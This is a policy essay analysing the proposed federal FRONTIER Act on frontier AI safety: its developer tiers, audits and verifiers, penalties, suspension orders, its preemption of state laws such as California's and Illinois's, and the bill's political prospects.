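The early attempts at preemption offered little to replace the state laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In March 2026 House Republican leaders and the White House hoped to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, after two attempts to attach it to unrelated legislation had failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption*. On March 20 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast reported that the privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

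On June 4 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, large developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits under federal law. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes this as turning the leading state rules into nationwide standards.

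The draft covered any state law "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three frontier laws. Trahan's office said it would also reach California's law on training-data summaries and parts of the state's law on watermarking AI content (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Two software and technology trade groups supported the draft. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, who had worked with Obernolte on the House AI task force, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

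The sponsors then split up the draft. Eleven bills on subjects such as research and training cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors narrowed the act's preemption of state law to three subjects connected with catastrophic risk, which won over Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticised the June draft.

### Whom the bill covers and what they would owe

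The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier also carries the duties of the one below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency report at each release; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; yearly registration |
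| Very large | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

The spending test would cover companies that the states treat as small. A laboratory that had earned $60 million in three years and spent $2 billion on AI would be a large developer under the bill but fall far short of the states' $500 million revenue threshold. This seems to me a good way to pick targets, since a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has many customers.

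A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days. The state laws let a company write a vague framework and then comply with it, so minimum requirements could be the bill's most useful change to the published documents if they are demanding enough. Developers would also have to give the Under Secretary unredacted copies of any documents they publish with redactions.

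The bill would close several gaps in the state definitions. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, even if nobody had been hurt. OpenAI would very probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face within 72 hours, although the bill does not define loss of control. The bill would also count help with a "cyber weapon" towards catastrophic risk, so a major attack could qualify even if a human hacker supervised the model throughout.

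The bill covers fewer false statements than California's law. It penalizes developers for falsehoods in transparency reports, in large developers' registration statements, and in the reports that very large developers file after an assessment. California's law also covers misleading claims in places such as blog posts and interviews. The bill has no whistleblower section, though the June draft had one. State whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, because they concern what employees may disclose rather than what developers must disclose.

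### Auditors who judge whether a plan is good enough

The bill's yearly compliance audit closely follows Illinois's and checks whether a company has followed its own framework. For very large developers, the bill adds a verifier who must judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. Precautions are adequate if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is.

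The process would run as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the Under Secretary and the company, listing any weaknesses and recommended corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether those steps are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted copy and sends the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary.

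If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Nobody can reliably quantify either the benefits or the risks. A company could claim enormous benefits from future medical research, and a verifier would struggle to show that a poorly understood risk of an engineered pandemic outweighed them. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Even so, someone outside the company would have to judge whether the plan was any good, which no state requires.

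The bill imposes no general duty to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though it requires the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill lets the developer decide whether to release a seriously threatening model. The objection is largely correct for a model that fails the verifier's test but poses no immediate danger.

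### Who could punish a developer or stop a model

The federal Attorney General could seek up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with at most $1 million for a single violation in California. The penalties would apply to every frontier developer, including the smaller ones that the states' penalty clauses exclude.

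State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports and could bring the same lawsuits. But if the federal Attorney General sued over the same violations, a state's case would have to wait. An administration friendly to a company could use this rule to take over a strong state case and settle it cheaply.

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding a present or impending catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

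The bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department's export letter to Anthropic in June gave no details of the security concern. Under the bill, a similar letter based on such a risk would be unenforceable unless the Secretary followed the new procedure. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving another reason, such as the danger of a foreign government obtaining the model.

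### What states would lose

Section 9(b) of the July bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. "New" is ambiguous, so a state could argue that a law already in force imposes nothing new. But the Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, so a state would be unwise to rely on that argument.

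States could still enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably continue. States could also regulate how people use AI and protect children from it.

The bill also expressly preserves state rules on buying AI. California could refuse to buy from a developer that did not publish the test results it wanted, even if it could no longer legally require publication. States could then use their purchasing power as the federal government does now, with the same limitation that a developer can avoid the conditions by giving up the sale.

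Parts of the clause are poorly drafted. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that it could displace state laws protecting patients and consumers. The section on incidents supports this warning because it covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones. The clause might therefore displace a state law requiring developers to report when a medical chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, even though the federal bill would not require such reports.

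Read literally, Section 9(b) could also have a result that its sponsors can hardly have intended: a state might be able to order a company to switch off a model but not to report the incident that made the shutdown necessary. The section would block the wider incident reporting and independent testing that California's agencies proposed in November. It does not mention technical standards or shutdown orders, so the agencies' proposals on those might survive unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal scheme.

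Timing is a more serious problem, because preemption would begin before the federal duties do. The bill sets no later date for preemption, so it would take effect on enactment. If the President signed the bill on March 1, 2027, the Under Secretary would have until August 28 to open a channel for incident reports, and companies would have until March 1, 2028 to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors. The verifiers' work would start later still, since the largest companies would have a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence. Congress could fix this quite easily by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

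### Would Illinois's audit survive?

On November 19 Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would leave more protective state laws in force. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, said the full text would follow, but ten days later Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that it was still unreleased. According to Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, the revision would also widen incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

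Illinois's yearly audit, due to begin in 2028, would fare differently under the three versions.

| Version | What happens to Illinois's audit |
|---|---|
| June draft | Probably blocked for three years, unless Congress renewed the freeze |
| July bill | Blocked with no end date; a federal compliance audit takes its place |
| November summary | Survives if it is more protective than the federal bill |

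If Alder, the imaginary developer that earned $3 billion in 2026, had earned another $1 billion over the previous two years and spent $6 billion on AI, it would be a large developer under the July bill's tiers but not a very large one. It would therefore need a compliance audit but not a verifier.

Suppose Alder follows its framework but leaves an alarming test result out of a transparency report. The federal auditor has to check only the framework, so it might miss the omission. Illinois's auditor also has to check transparency reports and internal-use summaries and look for false statements. Illinois's audit is more protective in this case, and it should survive if the federal statute sets only a floor.

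OpenAI would have a better argument for escaping Illinois's yearly audit. Its revenue of $13 billion in 2025 alone easily passes the revenue test for a very large developer, and it almost certainly passes the spending test too. A federal verifier would therefore assess its precautions at least twice a year, which OpenAI could argue is stricter overall than a yearly check on compliance. Illinois could answer that its audit still covers documents the verifier has no express duty to check. The ruling might depend on whether the judge compared the two laws as a whole, which would favor OpenAI, or duty by duty, which would favor Illinois.

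Congress should specify in the statute which of these methods to use and who applies it. Comparing duty by duty would give more predictable results. It would not necessarily require two separate audits, because Illinois already lets a suitable federal standard replace its own duties, and one auditor could probably do most of the work for both the federal and state requirements.

### The argument over one rulebook

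The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate therefore depends on state laws slowing adoption considerably, faster adoption making the economy more productive, and the Treasury collecting a good share of the gain. Broadband Breakfast notes that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own.

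Even if CCIA's estimate is right, it has little bearing on July's FRONTIER Act. CCIA was considering state AI laws in general, and counted 1,134 bills and 131 enacted laws in 2025. The federal bill would displace a small group of state laws that apply to a few very large companies. Those laws impose nothing on a hospital or bank that adopts AI.

Matt Schruers, who leads CCIA, made a more practical argument at a debate on December 1. As Keith reported, he pointed to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed for verification. He also warned that conflicting rules burden small businesses most. These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would leave age-verification laws in place, and few small businesses will train a model with more than 10^26 operations.

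I think the case for national rules is stronger for catastrophic risk. A federal office could recruit specialists that three state offices would otherwise compete for, and it could compare a developer's report with classified intelligence. An engineered disease would also spread across state borders. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, said at the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety.

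EPIC's director, Alan Butler, accepted that a federal law could bring consistency, but argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts as usual. If the federal law were strong enough, companies would in practice have a common standard, and states would have less reason to add to it. But a state could still add a stricter rule at any time, so industry would never get the certainty it wants.

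State legislators objected mainly to the three-year freeze in the June draft. Broadband Breakfast reported that 203 of them, from 42 states, signed a letter on June 16 warning that industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". Fiefia, one of the signers, said in December, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Events of the past year support his point. California's agencies proposed new incident rules only four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and a freeze would have blocked them.

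The July bill dropped the three-year limit along with the broad preemption, so it would restrict states on fewer subjects, but permanently. This makes the quality of federal enforcement much more important. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them. An official who disliked regulation could raise the spending threshold until few companies had to publish frameworks. The bill directs the official to keep dangerous developers covered, but someone would have to sue to enforce that. I think a federal floor is the better design because it would let states fill the gap, which the July version would not.

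### The bill after the election

H.R. 9925 has not become law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on July 23. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but at the start of December Trahan was still rewriting the bill and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. If Congress does not pass the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a member would have to reintroduce it.

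Democrats won both chambers in the November election, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Trahan can probably get a bill with a floor through the House without Obernolte. In the Senate, she would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. President Trump could then veto the bill, and an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

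Trump has asked for a light national standard that replaces state laws, but a federal minimum standard would leave the strictest state laws in force. Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in frontier safety but considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain under divided government. A compromise might combine a minimum standard with a list of subjects reserved for Congress. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, so more states may pass frontier laws before Congress does.

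### What federal contracts would still have to do

The FRONTIER Act contains no purchasing terms, and it excludes the federal government's own lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Agencies would still need contracts to protect their data, get accurate and reliable products, and keep the ability to change suppliers. They would also need contracts for every model below the bill's computing threshold, including a specialised model that helps decide who receives benefits.

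The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon would also remain a matter for contracts and other laws. Section 8 limits federal action based on imminent catastrophic risk, while the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its terms of use. If Congress wanted to protect suppliers that refuse certain military uses, or to ban those uses itself, it would have to write separate provisions.

For some purchases, a federal statute would make the buyer's work easier. The 200-person firm that resells a frontier model could give its agency the developer's published audit instead of trying to negotiate a special certificate. The agency could then spend its time testing the model for its own uses, such as checking whether it summarises medical records safely. For a secret military model, the developer could delay the public transparency report but would have to send it to the Under Secretary by the time of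 delivery.

Section 8 would be the exclusive route for any federal action that limits or conditions a model's deployment because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that an agency cannot suspend a model under GSA's clause for the same reason. A court might well reject that argument, since an agency that stops using a model does not prevent anyone else from using it. But before agencies rely on both systems, the sponsors should add a sentence preserving the government's ordinary rights as a customer, so that an official worried about a dangerous model does not have to wait for a court to rule.
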